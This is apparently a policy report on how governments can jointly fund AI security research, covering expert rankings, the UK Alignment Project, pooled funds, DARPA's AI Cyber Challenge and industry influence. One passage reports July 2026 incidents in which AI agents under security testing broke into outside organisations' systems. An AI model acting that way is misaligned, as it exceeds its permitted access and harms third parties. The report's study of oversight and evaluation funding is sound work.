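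Australia has drawn on the experience of larger organisations. Its institute's team includes people who worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and its agreements with Britain and Canada cover shared testing methods, according to Charlton. The national science agency, CSIRO, leads a project on how people can oversee capable AI systems, with support from the institute and British partners. This is sensible for a country that can pay only a small team. But it doesn't automatically give Australia access to models, because a British tester may have promised a developer not to discuss an unreleased model with anyone outside the British institute.

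### Why firms hold information back

Commercial secrecy is the hardest obstacle to remove. IFP says that developers keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret because of competition. A developer has little reason to tell an institute how to get the best performance out of a model unless it trusts the institute's staff to keep those techniques secret.

Leaks endanger the public as well as the firm. Anthropic required new Glasswing partners to meet its security requirements. In June, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. If so, restricting access gives defenders some time to fix their systems, but the need for restriction is a poor reason to keep findings about the risks secret for years.

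Legal worries are easier to address. A firm that reports a flaw to an institute in writing may fear that a claimant will later use the report to prove the firm knew about the danger. A government can reduce this fear by limiting how courts and regulators may use information that firms share voluntarily, as long as firms remain liable for the harm itself. Competition law is a concern when rivals share information. A warning about a particular attack should be fairly easy to defend, but an agreement on release dates or prices could look like a cartel. Firms can reduce the risk by reporting to a public institute, which passes on only what the others need to protect themselves.

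Anthropic has begun to share more since the incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents undergoing security tests broke into outside organisations' systems. Independent evaluators are to work inside the company, monitoring the computing figures it publishes, and could see records that no test of a finished model would reveal. Much remains closed to other researchers, including complete logs of internal incidents and detailed evidence on how well firms protect their model weights. The evaluators will be most useful to other governments if they can publish their conclusions without the company's approval and the company can't dismiss them for doing so.

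## Choosing which research questions to fund together

Governments that have settled access and secrecy still have to agree on what to study. Experts have ranked AI security research topics several times since 2025, but an important topic can still be a poor use of joint public money. In one ranking, the most important item was an American strategy for deterring foreign attacks on AI companies, which only the US government could write.

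### A test for joint public money

A research question suits joint funding if the answer to all four of these is yes:

1. Would answering it substantially reduce the risk of serious harm?
2. Are firms unlikely to answer it alone?
3. Can the partners share the result?
4. Do several states need it?

Governments should fund a topic together only if it passes every test, however well it does on some of them. If firms would do the work anyway, governments should leave it to them. If firms would not, but the result has to stay secret or only one state would use it, the state that needs it should pay for it alone. Many topics that fail as a whole contain a part that passes, so it is worth splitting a proposal before rejecting it.

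The hardest condition to check is whether firms would do the work without a subsidy, because a firm that wants one has reason to say it would not. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, predicts that firms will fix flaws that customers notice but underfund protection against foreign states. It argues that firms are also likely to neglect basic research on the unexpected abilities of larger models, which brings little immediate commercial return, and work on failures that arise when many AI agents interact, because it is unclear who would be liable. The memo argues from incentives and gives no spending figures, so a funder should also look at what companies already sell. If customers can buy a product that does the job, public money should probably go elsewhere.

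Governments can check whether several states need a result by each naming the agency that would use it. Asking how much each would pay is less informative, because a government that expects the others to pay has reason to understate its interest.

### The 2025 expert survey

The *Expert Survey*, led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ran from December 2024 to March 2025. It invited 515 specialists to rate topics from a list of 105, and 53 did so. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each topic on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic harm. The tractability statement was that $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplied the two average ratings to give each topic a "promise" score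 out of 25.

Tests of dangerous capabilities did best, making up six of the top ten topics. Cyber evaluations came fifth. Topics on protecting AI systems scored about as high for importance but lower for tractability. One of them, confidential computing, uses special hardware to shield data and model weights even while a chip is processing them.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | People who rated it |
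|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The survey's main weakness is its small number of raters. If one of the four people who rated cyber evaluations had scored the topic's importance one point lower, it would have dropped from fifth place to joint eighth. The published top 15 also includes two topics with an average tractability below 4, although the survey's stated cut-off is 4. About half of the respondents who described their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government, so the results are a poor guide to what states need.

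Costs have also changed since the survey. Testing one model on very long cyber tasks could now cost about $600,000 in computing, as estimated earlier, so $10 million would pay for about 16 rounds of tests and leave almost nothing for the people who design them. The exact order of the topics therefore deserves little weight. The broader finding, that a modest grant achieves more in evaluations than in securing infrastructure, is more credible because it holds for several topics in both areas.

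### The field-wide agenda: importance against cost-effectiveness

Gekker and colleagues drew up a list of 60 possible projects after interviewing five experts. At a workshop, 14 people, half of them from industry, added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts on each subject. The team combined the results in a formula:

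cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The researchers converted the importance scores from 1 to 5 into –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. The "+ 1" in the formula represents the proposed project, which they assume would contribute as much as each existing one.

The two resulting lists look very different. Here are the top five projects on each:

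| Rank | By importance | Score | By cost-effectiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | Library of security guidance and training | 2.29 |
| 2 | Sharing government threat intelligence with AI firms | 46.75 | Auditing protocols for AI companies | 1.74 |
| 3 | Frameworks for what AI agents may access | 46.00 | Specifications for expert attack tests (red-teaming) | 1.27 |
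| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Advice on responding to incidents | 1.00 |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Risk management for AI agents | 0.84 |

Auditing is the only project in the top ten on both lists. The library of guidance is the most cost-effective project, but its average importance is only 8.75, lower than if every expert had given it a 4. It ranks first because it would take little effort and face little competition.

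The importance scores are sensitive to individual votes. If all 14 experts rated a project and two of them changed a 4 to a 5, its average would rise by about 13 points, enough to move the tenth project to first place. The cost-effectiveness formula lowers a topic's score for every existing effort, but governments considering a joint project may be able to save money by combining work that several countries already do separately.

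The agenda discloses which of its recommendations could help its authors' companies. Two of the three authors from Irregular founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular could gain from the recommendations on auditing, red-teaming, security standards and public-private investment, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations on agents.

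These interests matter because auditing and red-teaming rank second and third for cost-effectiveness. RAND told the paper's reviewers about these interests and asked whether the method could favour the companies. There is no evidence that it did, but a government should get a second opinion on these two topics from people who do not sell the services.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, and a Chinese state research academy. They took part as individuals, and none worked for a US government agency. Their agreement suggests that researchers in rival countries consider the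 same questions worth studying, but it does not commit any government to funding the work.

The Consensus starts its advice for policymakers with cyber misuse, ahead of biological and chemical weapons and child safety, though it does not score its topics. One reason is that new AI capabilities have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The contributors want harder tests of what models can do in an attack, tools that help defenders fix flaws faster, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want researchers to retrain openly available models for harmful purposes, under controlled conditions, to find out how dangerous those models could become.

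According to the Consensus, the parties can share much of this research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. That seems too optimistic for cyber evaluations, because their techniques can also help a rival.

The contributors also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In child safety, for example, they consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is a lack of standardisation and adoption. Governments may therefore need a common standard more than a research fund, and should check whether they do before applying the four-part test.

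Agreement between the three exercises is weaker evidence than it appears, because the community is small. For instance, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave feedback on the *Expert Survey* and co-wrote the field-wide agenda. Still, the survey and the agenda used different methods, and both found that protecting model weights is important but expensive.

### Why work between AI security and cybersecurity finds no funder

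Researchers who study cyber misuse say they struggle to get grants, even though the subject may be a leading research priority. The Paris Peace Forum ran its ten-country consultation with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), starting with a round table in Paris in February 2026. They asked researchers from both fields what was holding back work that combined the two, and quoted the answers anonymously.

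Respondents said that most calls for proposals cover either AI development or cybersecurity operations, and that reviewers often understand only one of these fields. A representative of a Turkish public agency said this mismatch "often leads to the dismissal of high-potential research". Some projects were too applied for a research grant but not mature enough for a programme that pays for implementation.

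The two fields also look for different kinds of evidence. Cybersecurity researchers usually start from recorded incidents, while AI safety and security researchers try to anticipate capabilities that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a team wants to measure how much a new model would help an inexperienced attacker break into a hospital network. AI reviewers might find little new machine learning in the proposal, and cybersecurity reviewers might ask for evidence of real attacks, even though the project is meant to anticipate attacks before they happen.

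Many respondents adapt their projects to existing funding calls. If this is common, a funder that counts the proposals it receives will underestimate how many researchers would like to work between the fields. Funders also said they coordinate with each other only ad hoc, so two of them can each assume the other covers the subject.

Research on grants in other fields makes these complaints plausible. The Paris Peace Forum cites a 2016 *Nature* study by Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, which found that interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding. The disadvantage is smaller where funders do not organise their reviews by discipline, which suggests that how funders handle these proposals is part of the problem.

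The consultation cannot show how common the problem is. The white paper does not report how many people took part or how the organisers chose them. People with a grievance are more likely to respond, and rejected applicants have reason to blame the reviewers. Because the quotations are anonymous, readers cannot check whether the rejected proposals were good.

A funder could inexpensively test whether its review process undervalues proposals that combine AI and cybersecurity. It could send rejected combined proposals, along with some rejected proposals from a single field, to a panel with experts in both fields. Several people should read each proposal, because reviewers often disagree. If the panel gives higher ratings than the original reviewers did mainly to the combined proposals, the original review process was probably at fault, and a joint fund with mixed panels would help. If not,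 the proposals may have been weak.

The organisers plan to present a research roadmap, agreed between researchers and funders, in November 2026. Governments could rely on it more if it included the number of participants, their affiliations and how much they disagreed.

### Applying the test to four candidates

The answers below are judgements, but they show why topics with similar importance scores can need different funders.

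| Candidate | Would firms leave it undone? | Can partners share the result? | Do several states need it? | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cyber evaluations | Largely: they test their own models, but not independently | Methods, but not all test tasks | Yes | Joint fund |
| Incident reporting | Largely | Formats and anonymised cases | Yes | Joint fund for research, governments or members for the service |
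| Secure code generation | Mostly not | Benchmarks | Yes | Firms, with joint money for benchmarks |
| Hardware protection of weights | Only the protection against states | In part | Mainly those with frontier developers | Firms and national programmes |

**Shared cyber evaluations** are best suited to joint funding. Any state that depends on software needs to know what attackers could do with a new model, and a developer's tests of its own product aren't independent. Partners can share software, scoring rules and advice on token limits, while each keeps some tasks secret. Tests soon become too easy for new models, so the partners should budget for new tasks every year.

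The field-wide agenda supports evaluations less than the other rankings do. Its project closest to evaluations, a method for linking offensive cyber capabilities to their effects on society, scored only 13.18 for importance, though it was among the ten most cost-effective. The low importance score is a reason to start with a modest budget, but the case for doing the work jointly remains strong.

**Incident reporting** is cheap to research but expensive to run. In the agenda, recommendations for reporting protocols scored 0.59 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 0.08 for the organisations needed to share information. Researchers would have to define what counts as an incident, find ways to remove sensitive details from reports, and collect past cases for study. This research suits a joint fund because firms have little incentive to publicise their own failures, and a common format is much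 more useful when several countries adopt it. A permanent reporting centre needs a steadier source of income than research grants, such as membership fees or government budgets.

**Secure code generation** matters partly because AI was already writing about half of Google's new code by early 2026. But AI firms sell coding tools to customers who want code without security flaws. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that companies with frontier models may eventually outperform specialised tools built by others. AI firms should therefore pay for most of the development.

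Buyers still find it hard to judge whether a tool writes secure code. A public benchmark would help them compare products and reward firms that improve, and it would be as useful in Canada as in Germany. Governments may also need to pay to repair old software that their systems depend on. DARPA, for example, has a programme to translate C code automatically into Rust, a language that prevents many errors in how programs use memory.

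**Hardware protection of model weights** needs different funders for different parts. Chip makers and cloud companies already sell confidential computing, and Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to make it routine for AI models. Customers in regulated industries increasingly ask for it, so public money here would mostly replace private spending.

Confidential computing still relies on dozens of other components, and an attacker who compromises one of them may be able to reach the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger option, a sealed device that stores the weights and runs the model. Its only connection to the outside would carry users' requests and the model's answers. Existing security devices of this kind contain fairly simple chips, but this one would need a full AI processor and have to withstand physical attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

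A single firm has too little reason to pay for that much protection. The few states with frontier developers would benefit most, and they would want to keep some of the defences secret. The device therefore suits a national programme, most obviously an American one.

Research on limiting what a model's answers reveal could still be a joint project. An attacker who cannot open the device might copy much of the model's ability by sending it a huge number of requests and studying the answers. Researchers would need to calculate how much an attacker can learn from each answer and find ways to reduce it, for example by adding a little random noise. Universities could publish this work without revealing how the device resists physical attack, and any country that hosts valuable models in its data centres could use the results.

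## Pooled funds and programmes run with firms

Governments that agree on a research question can pay into one fund, often together with firms and foundations, or run a programme directly with firms. Both arrangements can provide money, models and expertise that a single government lacks, but they may also let AI companies influence research on their own products. The best-documented pooled fund, the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications and made 60 grants in its first round. A second round was planned for summer 2026 but now looks unlikely to happen this year.

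### The Alignment Project and its backers

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. New backers had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| Kind of backer | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | UK AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Australian AI Safety Institute |
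| AI and cloud firms | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million fund and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. The February announcements give no amount for any other backer and do not separate cash from computing credits, so it is unclear how much of the fund researchers could spend on salaries.

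Even the original £15 million was large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work and Transformer's main funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The British fund was worth about $20 million at launch, though many of its projects last longer than a year.

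Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control, so most of it is AI safety research. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals, to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and to stop such actions when a system does attempt them. Work on the second goal overlaps with AI security research. AISI also accepted proposals on software and hardware security if they addressed risks from AI.

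The three projects AISI chose as examples are fairly far from everyday security work. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists from Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules, incentives and a system's memory affect its behaviour. A Stanford team is testing a training method that should give more predictable results. The Alignment Project is therefore better evidence of how to run a joint fund than of what such a fund would achieve for AI security.

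### How 800 applications became 60 grants

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 projects, and 60 of those, in eight countries, received funding. Overall, about one in 13 applications succeeded.

Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first described the problem and their planned results in up to 500 words each, and justified their budget in 200. Reviewers judged whether the idea was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. AISI planned to finish this first stage a week after the deadline. A quick sift saves applicants from writing long proposals that have no chance, but it may miss good ideas from newcomers to the subject who do not yet know how to present them.

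Each shortlisted team then worked with a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigned to improve the proposal. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says sponsors could not sit on the final assessment panel, because they might argue for the projects they had helped. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions.

The sponsors had more influence than this separation suggests, since they also judged the quality of the short first-stage applications. At least 87% of applicants dropped out at that stage, before the independent panel saw anything. AISI used more outside reviewers in its earlier grants for protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks. British research councils led the selection, and more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, according to UK AISI. A panel then chose 20, a similar success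 rate of one in 15 or slightly less.

The £27 million was spread across 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more. That figure is a better guide to unmet demand than the full list of 800, although the panel presumably rejected some of the 41 because they were weak. The original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects at the same average, so the backers who joined later nearly doubled the programme.

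### The terms of a grant

Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million and covered all eligible costs. Researchers could also ask for cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, including dedicated hardware if their experiment needed it for security. AISI offered discussions with one of its experts, typically once a month.

The payment rules suited universities better than small organisations. AISI paid monthly in arrears, after the recipient had reported on agreed milestones, and made advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can pay a researcher's salary while it waits, but a new non-profit may have to borrow. Independent researchers could apply, but usually needed a host organisation to receive the money.

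Companies faced different terms. Under British subsidy law, a firm could not receive a grant if it had already received more than £315,000 of such support in three years. Some backers could instead invest in return for shares. This brought in start-ups that a grant-only scheme would have excluded, but investors have a reason to keep valuable findings private.

The Alignment Project does not give the researchers it funds a general right to publish. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the research and who funded it, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Recipients own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. AISI could therefore let another government or an AI firm use a new monitoring tool without paying for it again. A firm that received such a licence would benefit directly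 from the public money in the fund.

Applicants used a single form, but the money was not fully pooled. Each backer could score applications by its own criteria, and only some accepted applications from companies. The grant agreement was between the recipient and "the funder(s)". Projects funded directly by AISI were to last four to six months, while others could run for up to two years. Letting backers keep their own rules probably made them easier to recruit, but it also meant that a high score from the main panel did not guarantee an applicant funding from a suitable backer.

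### What happened to the second round

In February 2026 AISI and the government both said a second round would open that summer, and AISI repeated this on its website for a time. In a notice on *The Alignment Project*, AISI now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expects to offer other academic grants.

AISI does not explain the change there. The simplest explanation is that the first round used up the money. In February the government said £27 million was available for research, and AISI now reports on its website that over £27 million went to more than 60 projects in the first round. OpenAI's contribution was also for the "current round". If the money had run out, a second round would have needed new contributions, and AISI had not announced any. AISI may also have wanted to see results first or had too few staff to run another large competition, but there is no evidence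 for either.

A university that kept a team together in the hope of applying in summer 2026 would have lost money. Backers could prevent this by committing money for two rounds at the start, or by announcing the second only when they have the money. Splitting £27 million into two rounds would have meant fewer grants in the first, but reviewers could have learned from the early projects before awarding the rest.

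AISI's other schemes only partly replace the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Grants* describes its Challenge Fund, which offered universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 for work on questions including AI misuse and cyber-attacks. This work is closer to AI security research than the Alignment Project was, but a team that needs £800,000 to test a method on large models could not fund the whole project with such a grant.

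### First results

Some of the funded research has begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Alignment midtraining teaches a model how it should behave partway through its training, before the usual final adjustments. The paper cites OpenAI's research on how far the technique's effects carry over to new situations. At least some of the Alignment Project's money has therefore gone to testing a technique that OpenAI, one of its corporate backers, also studies.

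One paper is too little evidence to judge 60 projects. Its researchers had two funders, so they might have done the same work without the British grant. Most recipients will also have had their awards for less than a year, and some projects were due to last two. Counting papers now would favour short computer experiments over mathematics or security hardware.

### Three other ways to share the cost

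The AI Safety Fund, NSERC-CSE and the Common Good Cyber Fund, which the Paris Peace Forum includes in its survey of funders, divide control differently.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses | Who may apply | May researchers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, firms, foundations and investors | A panel and a selection board; backers may add their own scores | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | Depends on the project and backer |
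| AI Safety Fund | Four AI firms, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn | The fund's administrator, with expert advice | Universities, research institutes and start-ups in any country | Depends on the grant agreement |
| NSERC-CSE | Two Canadian public bodies | The research council, after peer review | Researchers at Canadian universities | Yes, the research is unclassified |
| Common Good Cyber Fund | Five foreign ministries and a US foundation | The fund, hosted by the Internet Society | Non-profits that work on cybersecurity for the public | Publication is not its main purpose |

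**The AI Safety Fund** belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It began in 2023 with initial commitments of more than $10 million, mainly to fund new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. This makes it more relevant to AI security than the Alignment Project, but also more prone to conflicts of interest. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, first ran the fund, with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over management, so the fund lost one of its protections against influence from the firms.

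**NSERC-CSE** is a joint scheme of Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals-intelligence agency. It supports a few large projects, each worth several million dollars over several years, whereas the Alignment Project's average grant is about C$830,000. A large grant lets a university build a team and train students in a subject, while many small ones let a funder try more ideas. The Canadian scheme doesn't bring in money from other countries, but they can read its results.

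**The Common Good Cyber Fund** pools money from Britain, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Australia and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. It expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026. The fund was set up to keep non-profit cybersecurity organisations running, not to pay for AI security research. Its model would suit a permanent incident-reporting service better than a research programme.

Britain, Canada and Australia support both this fund and the Alignment Project. They evidently accept that some of their money will go abroad, where many research councils cannot spend so easily.

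### Common pot or virtual pot

Governments that set up a joint fund must decide whether their money can pay for researchers in other countries. In a common pot, the shared money goes to the best proposals, wherever the researchers work. In a virtual pot, one panel ranks all the proposals, but each country pays only for its own researchers.

Suppose Britain and Germany contribute £2 million each, and Canada and Australia £1 million each. Ten teams apply for £1 million each. The panel ranks them and decides that the top eight are good enough to fund.

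| Rank | Team's country | Common pot | Virtual pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canada | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | Britain | Funded | Funded |
| 3 | Canada | Funded | Unfunded: Canada has spent its £1m |
| 4 | Britain | Funded | Funded |
| 5 | Britain | Funded | Unfunded: Britain has spent its £2m |
| 6 | Canada | Funded | Unfunded: Canada has spent its £1m |
| 7 | Australia | Unfunded: the pot is empty | Funded |
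| 8 | Germany | Unfunded: the pot is empty | Funded |
| 9 | Britain | Not good enough | Not good enough |
| 10 | Germany | Not good enough | Not good enough |

The common pot funds the six best proposals and leaves out the seventh and eighth, which are also good. The virtual pot funds only five, leaving out three good proposals, including the third best, and £1 million of German money goes unspent. If Germany insisted on spending that money at home, the tenth-ranked proposal would get a grant while the third-ranked one would not.

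The common pot produces better research for the money if the panel's ranking is sound. But Germany would pay £2 million and Australia £1 million and host no projects, while Canada would receive three times what it paid. Ministers may find that hard to defend, even if every country can use the results. Germany and Australia would also gain no trained staff, which matters to a government that wants its own experts.

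A virtual pot is harder to use when teams from several countries apply together. If the third proposal needed £500,000 for a Canadian team and £500,000 for a British one, it would go unfunded because Canada had spent its money, even though Britain could still pay its half.

A compromise is to let one country's unspent money pay for projects in another. Germany's spare £1 million would then pay for the third proposal. Every country would have at least one project, and only the fifth and sixth proposals would go unfunded. If a foundation added £2 million with no conditions on nationality, the fund could pay for all eight. European countries have long run similar joint calls, in which national money pays for most projects and the European Commission contributes to fill gaps.

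In AI security research, a common pot makes the most sense for tests and methods that every partner can use. A virtual pot is easier to justify when the aim is to build national expertise, or when export rules would stop a foreign team from sharing its work. Donors' money is most useful if it can go to any country, because it can then fund good projects that national rules exclude.

### Paying for results: the AI Cyber Challenge

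The US defence research agency DARPA ran its main project with AI firms as a prize competition, the AI Cyber Challenge. From 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the finalists model credits and technical support.

DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, and the seven teams that reached the final won $2 million each. The top three then shared another $8.5 million. The winner, Team Atlanta, included Georgia Tech, Samsung's research arm and universities in South Korea, so teams in the American programme could have foreign members.

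For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real software. The teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task.

That low figure covers the cost of running the systems but not of building them. Dividing the prize money by the 43 repairs gives nearly $690,000 per repair, but this is just as misleading, because anyone can reuse the software. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, and four did so when DARPA announced the results. DARPA therefore got seven reusable systems for $29.5 million, or about $4.2 million each, and the teams bore any development costs above their prizes. DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, added $1.4 million for teams that applied the technology to important software.

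AI has improved quickly since then. The Paris Peace Forum reports that Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious flaws in widely used software in under a month. A government that ran the same competition now would probably pay for work that newer models do more easily. The published systems may still save work if their users can connect them to better models. Repairing flaws as fast as AI finds them may be the harder problem. Attackers can also use published flaw-finding tools, which is a reason to release repair tools with them.

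A prize also needs a clear test. DARPA's organisers knew where they had planted flaws and could check whether a repair worked. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a method will keep a future AI system under control, so AISI had to judge proposals instead. A competition would suit parts of AI security where the organisers can attack the finished product, such as defences against prompt injection.

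DARPA and the National Science Foundation set up another programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. It is too recent to judge by its results.

### Partnerships with developers

A government can also work directly with a firm on the firm's own security. Gekker and colleagues distinguish five types of public-private partnership. Their examples are mostly American and differ a good deal in what they offer a foreign partner.

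| Type | What the government contributes | Difficulty for joint research |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Secure places to run or develop models, for example at the Department of Energy's laboratories | The site is under one country's control |
| Knowledge-sharing | Experts who attack a firm's defences to find weaknesses | The most useful findings are secret |
| Research and development | Support for long-term work such as new cryptography | The firm may want to own the results |
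| Regulatory | Security standards, and trials of how firms can meet them | Firms help to write rules that they must follow |
| Financial | Grants or subsidies for costly protection | Public money may replace the firm's own |

Research and development partnerships are the easiest to open to other governments. A group of countries could pay universities and firms to develop a new encryption method, then publish it. In a knowledge-sharing partnership, by contrast, an intelligence agency may test a developer's network by using secret techniques to break in. An ally could learn that the developer had passed the test, but probably not how the agency attacked.

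The paper points out that earlier partnerships often involved technology that governments had developed, so officials could demand security from the start. Frontier AI firms already have the models, staff and customers. Governments therefore have less control over the design and must either offer firms something they want or require security by law.

According to a RAND analysis that the paper cites, public-private partnerships in the United States often have contracts of more than 20 years. That may suit a secure data centre, but few people could predict which AI security research questions will matter that far ahead. A long contract for the building and short ones for the research would be more practical.

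Gekker and colleagues also want independent audits, possibly run by a joint board of government and industry. Such a board would know the technology well, but its audits would hardly be independent if the audited firms helped supervise them. Companies could give the board information without voting on its conclusions.

### Do firms shape the research they pay for?

When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) mentioned "questions over digital sovereignty" in its headline. The worry is reasonable, because a government that funds research to gain independent knowledge of AI risks will not gain that knowledge if the developers decide what researchers study.

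A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found that those sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. The studies' measured quality did not explain the difference. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer paying for tests of its own model, which may carry a similar risk of bias. A mathematician working on a general method has less reason to please a particular firm.

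Donors could influence which research a fund supports, but AISI's own interests had a more visible effect on the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that its research agenda is most detailed on subjects that AISI's teams and collaborators had already studied, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. It also suggests that applicants look at lists of problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but says that good ideas outside the agenda are welcome.

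Some of the fund's advisers have ties to firms or grant recipients. UK AISI's list of advisers includes Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, which received a grant. The advisers guide the fund's direction, but a separate board selects the projects. AISI also told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field and do not show that anyone acted improperly. AISI could still reassure other applicants by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

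OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its $7.5 million did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. The timing makes this plausible, because full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. But AISI's guidance had allowed every backer to score proposals by its own criteria, with no exception for AI firms, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had been backers since the launch.

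OpenAI's description of the division of labour is a subtler kind of influence. OpenAI says frontier firms are well placed to do research that needs their models and large amounts of computing, while outside researchers can explore theories and unusual ideas. This is sensible, but it directs outsiders towards work that is unlikely to reveal faults in a current product. AISI's three sample projects fit this pattern, although the paper on midtraining suggests that the fund also pays for more critical work.

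A proposal to show that a cheap attack defeats OpenAI's safeguards would be a good test of each scheme:

- **Alignment Project:** A panel would judge the proposal, but OpenAI might be able to score it as a backer. Publication would depend on the terms of the grant.
- **AI Safety Fund:** The proposal would fit the fund's purpose well, but an industry body that OpenAI helped to found would manage the grant.
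- **NSERC-CSE:** No AI firm pays for the scheme, and the researchers could publish. The possible conflict lies with the intelligence agency, which may have its own use for an unknown flaw.
- **AI Cyber Challenge:** The proposal would not fit, because the competition tested open-source software. For the same reason, the firms had little to gain from influencing the scores.

The Alignment Project's safeguards therefore look adequate for general research but too weak for tests of a backer's product. AISI could fix most of this weakness and still accept the firms' money. It could bar backers from scoring proposals to test their own products, and give researchers the right to publish any flaw they find after a fixed period for repairs. It could also name the backer behind each grant and say whether any backer had departed from the panel's ranking. Outsiders could then check whether critical proposals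 with high scores went unfunded more often than other high-scoring proposals.

A firm that pays a large share of a fund can also have influence without interfering in any single decision. OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for about 12 projects at the average grant size. If AISI hopes for a similar sum next time, its staff may hesitate to support research that embarrasses OpenAI. Governments can reduce that pressure by limiting each firm's share and by asking firms to fund several rounds before the first call opens.

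## Shared tests and a shared laboratory

Governments can also do research together instead of paying others to do it. In a shared test, each government's institute keeps its own staff and budget but works on common tasks. A shared laboratory has its own site, director and staff, and usually needs a treaty. Government institutes have run three large shared tests since 2024. No group of governments has built a shared laboratory for AI security research. The most expensive proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is mainly about building AI models.

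### The network of government institutes

The international network of government AI institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego a year later, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members now aim to agree on how to measure what advanced AI can do.

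The network can recommend a method, but it can't make members use it or make developers hand over a model. CFG pointed out in 2024 that the institutes would guide regulation rather than make it. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it can demand access to models under the AI Act, but that power is for EU enforcement and gives the other nine members no rights.

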